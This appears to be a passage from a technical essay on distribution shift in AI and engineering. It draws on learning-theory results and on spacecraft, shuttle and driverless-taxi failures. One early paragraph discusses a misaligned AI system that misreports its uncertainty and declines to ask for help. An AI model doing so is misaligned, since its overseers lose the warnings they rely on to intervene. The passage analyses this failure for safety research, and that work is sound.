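A mentor can only pass on what it knows. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so a learner that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, a learner that matches it perfectly has the same 10% chance. Kosoy's adviser must never take an unsafe action in any state the learner reaches, including states that nobody has seen before. An experienced surgeon may meet this standard for a routine operation, but nobody has the experience to meet it for a task that has never been done. The mentor must also answer in time. Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives, so safety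 during the wait depends on the fallback.

Stopping may not be safe, as when the Ariane 5 units shut down in flight. Liaw and Plaut's model assigns abstaining a reward of 0 in every state, however unfamiliar. That assumption may hold for a surgical robot that stops before the first cut, but not for one that stops halfway through an operation. A fallback that is safe at the start of a deployment may therefore become unsafe later, and a cautious learner would have to avoid states from which it could no longer stop safely. Neither Liaw and Plaut's learner nor the quitting agents plan for this. Bonagiri and colleagues instruct an agent when to quit, but not to preserve its ability to do so.

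A sudden drop in reward inside the trusted region could be fatal to a learner without a mentor on its first visit. A mentor can sometimes protect a learner from such a drop. If the mentor keeps well back from a cliff, for example, a learner at a nearby position can safely copy its action. This local generalisation fails when two states look alike but need different actions. Two patient records may differ only in one allergy entry, yet the right prescription for one patient could kill the other.

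A larger L can allow for steeper changes, but the learner may then need far more questions. If L is 1,000 times larger, the learner must make ε 1,000 times smaller to keep the same bound on risk per mistake. The number of questions needed to cover the states then grows by a factor of up to 1,000ⁿ, which is a billion in three dimensions. A better encoding could separate the two records, but developers could build it only if they already knew that allergies matter. Plaut also sees a problem with *close calls*, such as a car that misses another by a few centimetres. The near miss and the crash are very similar states, but only the crash is irreparable, and assumptions of gradual change do not describe this well.

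A misaligned system may not ask for help even if it recognises that it should. Plaut accepts that such a system would probably misreport its uncertainty, but replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training a system to be aligned, not a way to catch one that is already misaligned. A system that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about what to pursue. This reply is reasonable if training produces that uncertainty, but the CoinRun agents did not treat their goal as uncertain and ran confidently to the wall.

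Developers can avoid relying on the system's willingness to ask for help by putting that decision outside the system. In the mentor algorithm, a fixed distance test determines when the learner asks, whatever action it proposes. But the test has to measure distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect out-of-distribution detector. If developers instead train the system to recognise unfamiliar situations, that ability is also learned and may fail under the same distribution shift it is supposed to detect.

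## A classification of shifts by what could repair them

Shifts can be sorted into four classes by the least demanding remedy that would repair them. For example, a new label can correct a spam filter, but it comes too late to help a learner that has already entered Hell. This classification is a synthesis of the results discussed so far, not an established standard.

| Class | What is enough to meet the goal | Example |
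|---|---|---|
| Settled in advance | Data and knowledge available before deployment, including from safe tests | Adjusting a diagnostic model to a known fall in the infection rate |
| Repairable by feedback | Survivable errors, and corrections that arrive before the harm adds up | A spam filter retrained every day |
| Manageable with help or a fallback | A mentor's answer or a known safe action, in time to prevent an irreparable error | Heaven or Hell with a mentor who knows the way |
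| Intractable | Nothing, under the stated conditions | Heaven or Hell with no mentor and no chance to wait |

### A decision procedure

A shift has a class only relative to a goal and a set of conditions, so the procedure starts with those.

1. State the goal, what counts as one attempt, and the information, actions and assumptions the learner is allowed.
2. Do the data available before deployment determine an acceptable action in every situation the system is likely to meet? If so, the shift is settled in advance.
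3. If not, can both the system and its repair channel survive the likely errors, and will corrections arrive before the total loss exceeds what the goal allows? If so, the shift is repairable by feedback.
4. If not, can the system, or a mechanism outside it, recognise dangerous situations in time, and is there then help or a fallback good enough for the goal? If so, the shift is manageable.
5. If not, look for a proof that no learner can succeed, such as a two-world argument. With a proof, the shift is intractable. Without one, the case stays open.

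What could repair a shift depends on the conditions. Plaut's coffee robot, for example, never saw a vase in training. If it breaks a cheap vase, the owner can complain and replace it, and the robot can learn from the complaint. If the vase is an heirloom, the robot needs to ask first or make the coffee elsewhere. If it can do neither and must choose at once between knocking the vase over and leaving the coffee unmade, the two-world argument applies and no learner can guarantee the right choice.

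The last step distinguishes a proof that no remedy exists from a failure to find one. For example, the systems whose status Guo's survey leaves open do not yet belong to any class.

Most deployments also involve several kinds of error, and each can belong to a different class. A plan that covers the common errors may still not cover the one that ends the attempt.

### An existing scheme for imitation learning

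Imitation learning trains a controller on an expert's demonstrations. Once deployed, the controller causes its own distribution shift, because each action affects what it sees next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to brake whenever it has just braked, since this predicts the human driver's action almost perfectly. When the car drives itself, one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another, and the car ends up in situations the driver never demonstrated.

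"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" distinguishes three regimes by how well the learner can copy the expert and how much the demonstrations cover. Here T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the learner's error rate on the expert's states.

- **Easy:** the learner is able to represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough demonstrations, ε falls to zero and there are no errors to compound.
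- **Goldilocks:** some error is unavoidable, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach. No state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert.
- **Hard:** some error is unavoidable, and the learner's mistakes can take it to states that the expert never visits.

In the Goldilocks regime, the loss from plain copying can reach order TCε if each error adds at most one unit. A simulator can reduce this to order Tε without querying the expert again. The developers run the learner in the simulator to see which states it reaches, then give more weight to the expert's demonstrations in those states. This is the usual reweighting for covariate shift. It fails in the hard regime, where some states have no demonstrations and the learner needs an expert who can label the states it visits.

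Even expert feedback helps less when errors take a long time to undo. In an appendix, Spencer and colleagues compare three small environments in which one state adds no loss and every other state adds one unit of loss per step. If the right action leads straight back to the good state, expert feedback limits the total loss to order Tε. If the way back takes k steps, each of the roughly Tε errors can add k units, and the total is of order kTε. If there is no way back, an error can add loss at every remaining step, and the total can reach order T²ε for every algorithm they consider.

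Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the learner errs once in 10,000 steps on average. The three bounds are then 0.1 units, 1 unit (for k = 10), and 100 units. The average loss in the third environment is about 48 units, because a fatal error, when one occurs, comes halfway through the run on average.

The easy regime corresponds to shifts settled in advance, and so does the Goldilocks regime if the developers have an accurate simulator. Feedback can repair hard problems in which the learner can recover from its mistakes. But an environment that doesn't allow recovery may still be tractable. The T²ε result applies to learners that keep making errors at rate ε once they run alone. A mentor who steps in before the fatal action, or a fallback at that point, can prevent it. Even for a learner running alone, the bound for 1,000 steps would be only 0.01 units if ε were one in 100 million.

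A second difference is that these learners train over many separate runs. An unrecoverable error ruins only one run, and the expert's labels from that run still improve the next. Single-chance deployment has no next run, so developers would have to collect those labels in a simulator or a rehearsal.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but they could not check this with the standard tests. On most of seven control tasks, plain copying scored about as well as the expert, which puts those tasks in the easy regime. Good results on them are therefore little evidence that a method can handle the other two regimes.

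### Ariane 5 and its identical spare

Engineers can often move a case into an easier class by adding a spare unit, slowing the process down, making changes reversible or taking smaller steps. Official reports on space missions are a good test of these measures, because they describe in detail what failed and what might have prevented it.

The shift that destroyed Ariane 5 could have been caught before launch, because the project had everything it needed to find the fault. The software that failed was aligning the guidance unit, a task that only matters before lift-off. It ran for about 40 seconds into the flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4, which the project kept so that the two rockets would have common software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four, reasoning that the other three were physically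 limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three stayed within range on Ariane 4's trajectory but overflowed on Ariane 5's.

The project had also planned to include the real guidance units in its simulations of whole flights. It dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

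Ariane 5 carried a spare guidance unit, but with the same hardware and software as the active one. Such a spare protects against random faults. If each unit fails independently on 1% of flights, both fail on one flight in 10,000. But if 1% of flights contain a situation the software cannot handle, both units fail on 1% of flights. To move a case into an easier class, a spare has to respond differently from the unit it replaces. The Board found a bias towards protecting against random failures throughout the programme, and argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

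A shift can also change class over time. A ground test would have been enough before launch, but after lift-off no correction could have arrived soon enough.

### Mars Observer, James Webb and time to react

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit around Mars and just after it began to pressurise its propellant tanks. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) found no conclusive evidence of the cause, but judged a slow leak of oxidiser to be the most probable one. During the 11-month flight, small amounts could have leaked backwards through check valves, which are meant to let fluid through in only one direction, and condensed in cold tubing. Pressurisation would then have pushed the oxidiser into the fuel line, where it would have ignited on contact with the fuel and could have burst the tubing. A separate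 review board at JPL reached the same general conclusions.

The valves had a good record on satellites in Earth orbit, and the project accepted them on the grounds of similarity. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, late in the project, managers postponed this until the spacecraft approached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other missions. The valves then had to hold back the oxidiser for 11 months, at much lower temperatures. An engineer quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) saw no fault in the valves themselves, which "were never intended to be operated that way". The postponement was meant to reduce one risk, but it put the valves in conditions where no one knew how they would behave.

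No ground test could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness, but a simpler test might still have given a warning. After the loss, JPL tested valves identical to those on the spacecraft. Extrapolated to 11 months, the results implied a leak of one to two grams even if every valve worked normally. The board calculated that burning less than a tenth of a gram could release enough heat to melt a centimetre of the tubing. This does not prove that the spacecraft was lost this way, and most experiments that mixed fuel and oxidiser in similar plumbing produced no surge in pressure. But if the project had measured this leak rate before launch, it would have known that the valves' record was not enough to rely on, and it could have added a barrier or gone back to the five-day plan.

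Controllers also had no feedback while the tanks were pressurised, because they had turned off the transmitter to protect it from the shock of the small explosive charges that open the valves. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board concluded that a more gradual sequence, with telemetry at each step, could well have let controllers detect and correct a potentially catastrophic failure.

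Telemetry alone would not have been enough. The sequence opened two valves five minutes apart, and a signal from the spacecraft took 19 minutes to reach Earth. A command sent in response to the first valve could not have arrived until at least 38 minutes after it opened, when the second was already open. There was time for a longer pause between the valves, since the main engine was not due to fire for another 68 hours. But a pause would have helped only if opening the first valve gave a visible sign of trouble, and the spacecraft could not measure temperatures in the part of the system where the oxidiser would have collected.

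The James Webb Space Telescope was also a single-chance deployment, and it worked. It had to unfold its mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court in space, too far away for a repair crew to reach. According to its builder, Northrop Grumman, it had more than 344 single points of failure, any of which could jeopardise the mission, and no facility was large enough to test the whole observatory in the conditions it would face. *James Webb Space Telescope fully deploys, Northrop Grumman marks sunshield success* (Gebhardt and Warren, 2022) reports that the last section of the mirror locked into place on 8 January 2022, and that the critical deployments had no major problems.

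If 344 parts each work 99% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them work is only about 3%. At 99.9% each, the chance is 71%, and a 90% chance requires each part to fail less than once in about 3,300 attempts. Webb's success shows that a single-chance deployment can succeed without a full rehearsal. It does not show which of these reliabilities was closest to the real one, because a mission with a 71% chance of success usually succeeds too.

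Part of the explanation is effort. Some 20,000 people worked on the telescope over almost two decades, according to Shapiro (2022) in *The James Webb telescope had 344 ‘single point failures’ before launch*. The team could also stop between steps. Gebhardt and Warren report that it once added a day to the schedule to study the telescope's temperatures and work out a plan, and sent no deployment commands in the meantime. The half-unfolded telescope could safely wait, so the team had a fallback and could use the results of one step before starting the next. Some failures would still have been irreparable, but the team did not have to anticipate every problem before launch.

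### Viking 1 and the missing rollback

The Viking 1 lander was lost because engineers sent it a faulty update, not because its environment was unfamiliar. It had already worked on Mars for more than six years. Its loss shows how a case can stop being repairable by feedback.

By January 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that engineers devised a new charging routine and transmitted it on 19 November. A NASA mission page dates the faulty command to 11 November. The new routine overwrote the instructions for pointing the main antenna at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna. The mistake therefore cut off both the lander's signals and any correction from Earth.

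The engineers soon recognised what had happened, so they did not lack information. They used an old simulation program to calculate where the antenna would now point and found that it would sweep across the Earth only by chance, on particular days. They sent commands for months but got no answer. In April 1983, JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that contact probably could not be restored.

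Earlier in 1982, the team had prepared for a loss of contact. If about two months passed without a command from Earth, the lander would start transmitting on its own. Mudgway explains that this was a precaution in case the last receiver failed. But the automatic transmissions depended on the same pointing instructions, so the update disabled the precaution too.

A *rollback*, an automatic return to the last version that worked, might have saved the lander. The lander could have kept a copy of its old pointing instructions and restored them after, say, two weeks without a valid command. NASA's Magellan spacecraft, which mapped Venus by radar, had a fallback that served a similar purpose. When controllers sent it two sets of commands too close together, it entered a safe mode that turned its antenna towards Earth. According to JPL, Magellan lost only four mapping orbits because of the mistake.

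Neither a rollback nor a correction from Earth helps if no one notices the error in time. NASA lost another orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, in November 2006. SpaceNews reported that a review board traced the loss to a computer error made five months earlier. That was ample time to send a correction to Mars, but only if someone had noticed the error.

### Driverless taxis and smaller steps

Companies that run driverless taxis usually start with an employee behind the wheel, then remove the employee from a few cars in a small area, and later add more cars and cities. Each new city brings a distribution shift, because streets, weather and driving habits differ. Many of the resulting errors are repairable by feedback. A taxi that takes a poor route or blocks a lane does little harm, and one software update can correct the whole fleet. A fatal crash is irreparable for the victim, even if the fleet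 learns from it.

Smaller steps reduce the number of people harmed before a fault is fixed. Suppose a fault that appears only in the new city causes a serious crash every 100,000 km on average, and the company needs a week after the first crash to fix it. If each car drives 200 km a day, a fleet of 20 covers 28,000 km in that week and a fleet of 1,000 covers 1.4 million. Counting the first crash, the small fleet has an average of about 1.3 serious crashes before the fix and the large one has 15. The small fleet also takes 25 days on average to have its first such crash, so a first month without one is weak evidence of safety, and showing that such crashes are rare takes far more driving.

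Keeping the fleet small does not prevent the first crash. To prevent it, the cars need a fallback, usually slowing down and stopping at the side of the road, but this is not always safe. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, which could correct the fleet's behaviour only after she had been injured.

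### Failures that end a project but not its builders

Some failures are hard to classify because they end one attempt but provide feedback for another. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, but other companies continued to expand theirs. Ariane 5 is a clearer example because its failed first flight could not be repeated, yet the same type of rocket later launched the James Webb telescope, shown folded inside the nose cone in NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope*.

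The procedure deals with such cases by requiring people to say what counts as one attempt. They may need to apply it separately for the flight, the programme and anyone else with a stake in the result. A failed attempt provides useful feedback for the next only if the builders can find out what went wrong and still have the means to try again. Searchers recovered both of Ariane 5's guidance units, and data in the units' memory showed precisely how they had failed. Mars Observer left no wreckage and no telemetry from its last minutes. Its investigators considered 59 scenarios and could only narrow them to one most probable cause and three other potential causes, so a new mission of the same design would have had to guard against all four.

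The next attempt must also be similar enough for the lesson to apply. NASA had conceived Mars Observer as the first of a series of spacecraft built on the same principles, so lessons from its loss could have improved the second. But NASA cancelled the later missions, and design changes left the spacecraft with less and less in common with the satellites it was based on. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board concluded that the project had kept using production-line methods for a spacecraft that had become one of a kind. The cancellation brought the mission closer to a single-chance deployment, even though the spacecraft's environment had not changed.

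A builder's ability to try again does not help people outside the project who suffer irreparable harm. A taxi company may be able to treat a fatal crash as a repairable error if it goes on to make its fleet safer. But if the goal is that no passenger or pedestrian dies, no later improvement can make up for the crash. The company then needs a remedy that works before the first fatal crash, even if it could survive several and learn from them.

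## Telling tractable from intractable shifts before deployment

Before deployment, developers have labelled training data and, at best, a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions. They can use the sample to check whether the inputs have changed and whether the training data cover the new inputs, but by the two-world argument, they cannot use it to tell whether the right answers have changed.

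### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Developers can test for a shift by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. They mix equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, label each with its origin, train the classifier on half of the mixture and test it on the other half. If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on average. With 1,000 test inputs, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% accuracy is strong evidence of a shift.

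A result near 50% is much weaker evidence of safety. The best possible accuracy at telling training inputs from deployment inputs is (1 + D)/2, where D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose one deployment input in 1,000 is of a kind that never occurs in training and the rest are unchanged. Then D is 0.001, and even the best possible classifier scores 50.05%. The test would need about 4 million inputs to put that score two standard deviations above chance. A system that handles 10,000 inputs a day would receive about ten of the new kind on its first day, and one might be enough to end the deployment.

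The classifier may also be too simple to detect a difference, as when a single threshold has to separate the interleaved source and target points. A test that could detect every difference would need too many samples to be practical. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input features.

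A large difference, however, may be harmless. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) describes inputs on a circle, which a straight line through the centre divides into two classes. All the training inputs lie in the lower right quarter. Deployment inputs in the upper left quarter are as far away as possible, but each lies directly opposite a point in the training region and must have the opposite label, so a classifier that is right in training is right there too. Inputs in the upper right quarter are closer, but the dividing line may run through that quarter. If all the training inputs have the same label, even the best classifier mislabels 25% of the upper right inputs on average. A standard measure of distance nevertheless ranks the shift to the upper left as the worse of the two.

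### Measuring what the data leave undecided

What matters is how far the rules that still fit the data disagree on the new inputs. Dong and colleagues measure this with *Posterior Target Label Uncertainty* (PTLU). They start from a prior, a probability for every combination of source distribution, target distribution and labelling rule that the learner considers possible. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data then update these probabilities, and any rule that contradicts a known label drops out. For each target input x, the remaining rules give a probability to each label. PTLU is the average entropy of those probabilities:

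U = average over target inputs x of H(label | x, data)

Measured in bits, the entropy H is 0 if the remaining rules agree and 1 if two labels are equally likely.

With two possible labels, let e\* be the lowest error any learner can achieve, averaged over the worlds that are still possible. Dong and colleagues prove that every learner's error is at least U²/4 + e\*². Applied to the best learner, this means e\* is at least (1 − √(1 − U²))/2. It is also at most U/2, because the probability of the less likely label is at most half the entropy. With k > 2 labels, the lower bound on e\* is (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1).

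Suppose only two worlds, A and B, fit the data. If they disagree on a share r of the target inputs and A has probability w, then U = rH(w). The best learner predicts according to the more probable world, so e\* is r times the probability of the less probable one.

| Share of inputs in dispute | Probability of A | PTLU (bits) | Lowest possible error | Bound U²/4 + e\*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
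| 30% | 50% | 0.30 | 15% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 0.14 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.08 | 1% | 0.2% |

The low error in the last row comes from the prior. The two worlds disagree about every target input and the data fit both equally well, but the prior gave A a probability of 99%, so the lowest possible error is 1%. If the actual world is B, a learner that follows A is wrong on every target input. Someone who started with equal probabilities would get a PTLU of 1 bit from the same data.

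A well-founded prior can make unlabelled inputs very informative. In another example by Dong and colleagues, the learner knows that the class boundary always passes through the middle of the target inputs. It can then locate the boundary from an unlabelled sample and tell which class is on which side from one labelled training example, so PTLU falls to zero.

Estimating the average from a sample is much easier than choosing the prior. With two labels, 10,000 target inputs and an error margin of 0.02, the bound holds with a probability above 99.9%. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify the prior precisely. No one can list all the rules that a large neural network could have learned from its data, either. For now, PTLU is more useful for stating what a safety claim depends on than for testing the claim.

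### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

Testable learning with distribution shift replaces the prior with an assumption that some rule in a known class is right in both training and deployment. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It then either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects the whole deployment sample. Klivans and colleagues require two guarantees, each with high probability:

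- *Soundness:* if the learner accepts, its classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
- *Completeness:* if the inputs have not shifted, the learner accepts.

Completeness requires the learner to accept when there is no shift, which prevents it from achieving soundness by rejecting everything. But the learner may still reject a harmless shift, so a rejection does not prove that the shift is intractable.

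The main algorithm compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to k input features. If the moments of the two samples match closely, every polynomial of degree k with moderate coefficients has almost the same average in deployment as in training. Suppose one such polynomial lies above the correct rule at every input, another lies below it, and the gap between them is small on the training distribution. Matching moments keep the gap small in deployment too, so a polynomial that fits the training labels well must also be close to the correct rule there. This argument assumes nothing about the deployment inputs, but the algorithm can require a lot of computation, since 100 features have about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4.

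The guarantees cover fairly simple rules and usually assume a well-behaved training distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms with such guarantees for neural networks. In the table, d is the number of features and ε is the allowed error. A halfspace is a rule with a single flat boundary between two classes.

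| Rules to learn | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any halfspace, with noiseless labels | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over yes-or-no features | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with few extreme values | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
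| Convex sets | Gaussian | At least 2^Ω(d) |

The last row shows that certifying a classifier under shift can take far longer than learning it. Without a shift, known algorithms learn convex sets in time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is the number of features. For 100 features, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 1,000 steps, compared with 10³⁰ for a learner that must also accept or reject.

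*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, November 2026) proves that a broad family of algorithms needs d^Ω(1/ε²) time to learn rules made of just two halfspaces, even with Gaussian training data. Here d is the dimension of the data and ε is the allowed error. The family includes most methods that learn from averages over the data, such as gradient descent. Cutting the allowed error from 10% to 5% can therefore quadruple the exponent.

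The other paper, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026), covers the case where no rule in the class is perfect. The guarantee then depends on λ, the lowest total of training and deployment error that a single rule can achieve. The older guarantee also includes the best achievable training error, and the paper shows how to remove that term. If the best achievable training error is 5% and there is no shift, λ is 10%, so the older guarantee allows an error of 15% and the new one allows 10%. But λ is unavoidable in the worst case, and developers generally cannot estimate it without deployment labels.

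This matters most when the labels change but the inputs do not. If every "cat" label becomes "dog", the inputs pass every test, and the learner must accept them to satisfy completeness. Its classifier is then wrong about almost everything. The theorem still holds, because λ is 1 here and the guarantee permits any error.

The learner also relies on the assumption about its training inputs. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that no test can establish from samples that an arbitrary distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation distance. The paper describes how testable learning avoids this problem by checking only the properties the learning algorithm needs, which developers can do for some classes of rules.

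### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole deployment because part of it is unfamiliar can be wasteful. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) study a learner that abstains on individual inputs instead. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 could classify ordinary scans and refer unusual ones, such as those showing COVID-19, to a doctor.

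Their learner also receives a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. It first trains a classifier h, then searches for a second classifier that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. In effect, each classifier it finds is the second world in a two-world argument, and the learner abstains instead of choosing between the worlds.

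The guarantee limits the share of deployment inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong, and the share of training-like inputs that it rejects. It cannot limit rejections in deployment in the same way, because every deployment input may be unfamiliar. If the learner rejects 1% of training-like inputs and the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions is 0.3, it may reject up to 31% of deployment inputs.

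This protection requires more data. If the class of rules has VC dimension 10 and the learner has 100,000 examples, Goldwasser and colleagues' error bound is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with 0.01% when there is no shift. They prove that the bound's slower decrease with more examples is unavoidable. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs in both training and deployment, no learner can guarantee that the combined rate of errors and rejections will stay below roughly 10%.

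The deployment sample is essential because some dangers are visible only in a group of inputs. For example, an adversary who finds one input that h gets wrong can send thousands of copies, which look suspicious only when seen together. When Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mix of upper and lower case, most of the letters that a simple version of their method rejected were capitals.

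Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient method for rejecting whole samples gives an efficient method for abstaining on single inputs, and vice versa, if the method works for every training distribution. This holds even though rejecting a whole sample seems a much cruder ability. A learner that rejects a sample of m inputs has distinguished it from training data, so it can be used to guess whether a single input came from training or deployment, with accuracy better than chance by an amount of order 1/m. Their algorithm combines many such guesses to divide the possible inputs into regions, then abstains in those that contain almost only deployment inputs.

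Without assumptions on the training distribution, both tasks are hard even for halfspaces, because they are at least as hard as a long-studied problem that had no known efficient algorithm when the paper appeared. The difficulty disappears if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before deployment. Developers who can run safe experiments may therefore be able to certify systems that they could not certify from passively collected data.

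Assumptions about the training distribution also help. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time for several classes of rules from exponential to polynomial in the number of features. Its method can also accept a whole deployment whenever the inputs are close to the training inputs, even if the two distributions are not identical, so it is less likely to reject a harmless shift.

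### Recognising unfamiliar inputs without a deployment sample

Before a single-chance deployment, developers may have no sample of deployment inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector must then learn which inputs to reject from training data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this is possible. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable as training data grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given family.

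No algorithm can learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones for every possible pair of distributions, because the two kinds of input may overlap. Detection can fail even without overlap, because an input that has not appeared in training may be a rare familiar case or a new kind, and the training data can be the same in both situations. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

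*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies detection under the stronger assumption that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as training examples are added. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

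Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and standard benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. This calls for caution in a new deployment, because developers cannot measure the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs until they have seen the unfamiliar ones. The gap may also be small, as with the moved coin in CoinRun, which sophisticated detectors did not reliably detect.

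### Models that agree in testing and disagree afterwards

Developers can look for rival rules more easily by training the same model several times. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their experiments, image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values had nearly the same accuracy on standard test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones.

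In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

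D'Amour and colleagues also use a simple epidemic model to show that the cause need not be complicated. Early cases grow at a rate equal to the daily transmission rate minus the daily recovery rate, so an infection with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 at first grows as fast as one with rates of 0.7 and 0.5. If nothing else changes, the first eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. A forecaster cannot tell the two apart from early growth alone, but can if they also know how long patients stay infectious.

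Agreement between models can sometimes be used to forecast accuracy without new labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many models in old and new conditions. When they plotted accuracy in the new conditions against accuracy in the old ones, on rescaled axes, the points often lay on a straight line. When they did, the rates at which pairs of models agreed followed nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to forecast a model's accuracy in the new conditions from its known accuracy in the old ones.

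The forecast depends on how the models come to differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that when developers adapt several copies of one large pretrained model, the pattern appears reliably if the copies start with different random final layers, but not if they only see the data in a different order. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, showed that noisy labels and irrelevant features can cause models with better accuracy in the old conditions to do worse in the new ones.

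Disagreement between models is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one must be wrong. But models that agree may all have learned the same misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph. Agreement also can't reveal a shift in which the right answers change but the inputs don't, because the models' answers stay the same. It can still help forecast average accuracy under shifts like those where it has worked before, but average accuracy is of little use in predicting failure on a rare input that could end a deployment.

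### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The temperature at launch was about 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, so the input was clearly outside the data even without a statistical test.

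The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but the company's managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the discussion of past flights had considered only the seven with damaged O-rings, which launched at 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common in colder launches. Of the 23 earlier flights with usable records, all four at 63°F or below had damage to these joints, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above.

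Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, worked out what these data implied. Each flight had six of the relevant joints, each with a main O-ring. If p is the probability of damage to one of these rings at a temperature of t degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

This gives a probability of ring damage of about 5% at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. At 82%, nearly five of the six rings would be damaged on average. Damage to a main ring did not always destroy the shuttle, because each joint had a second ring. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

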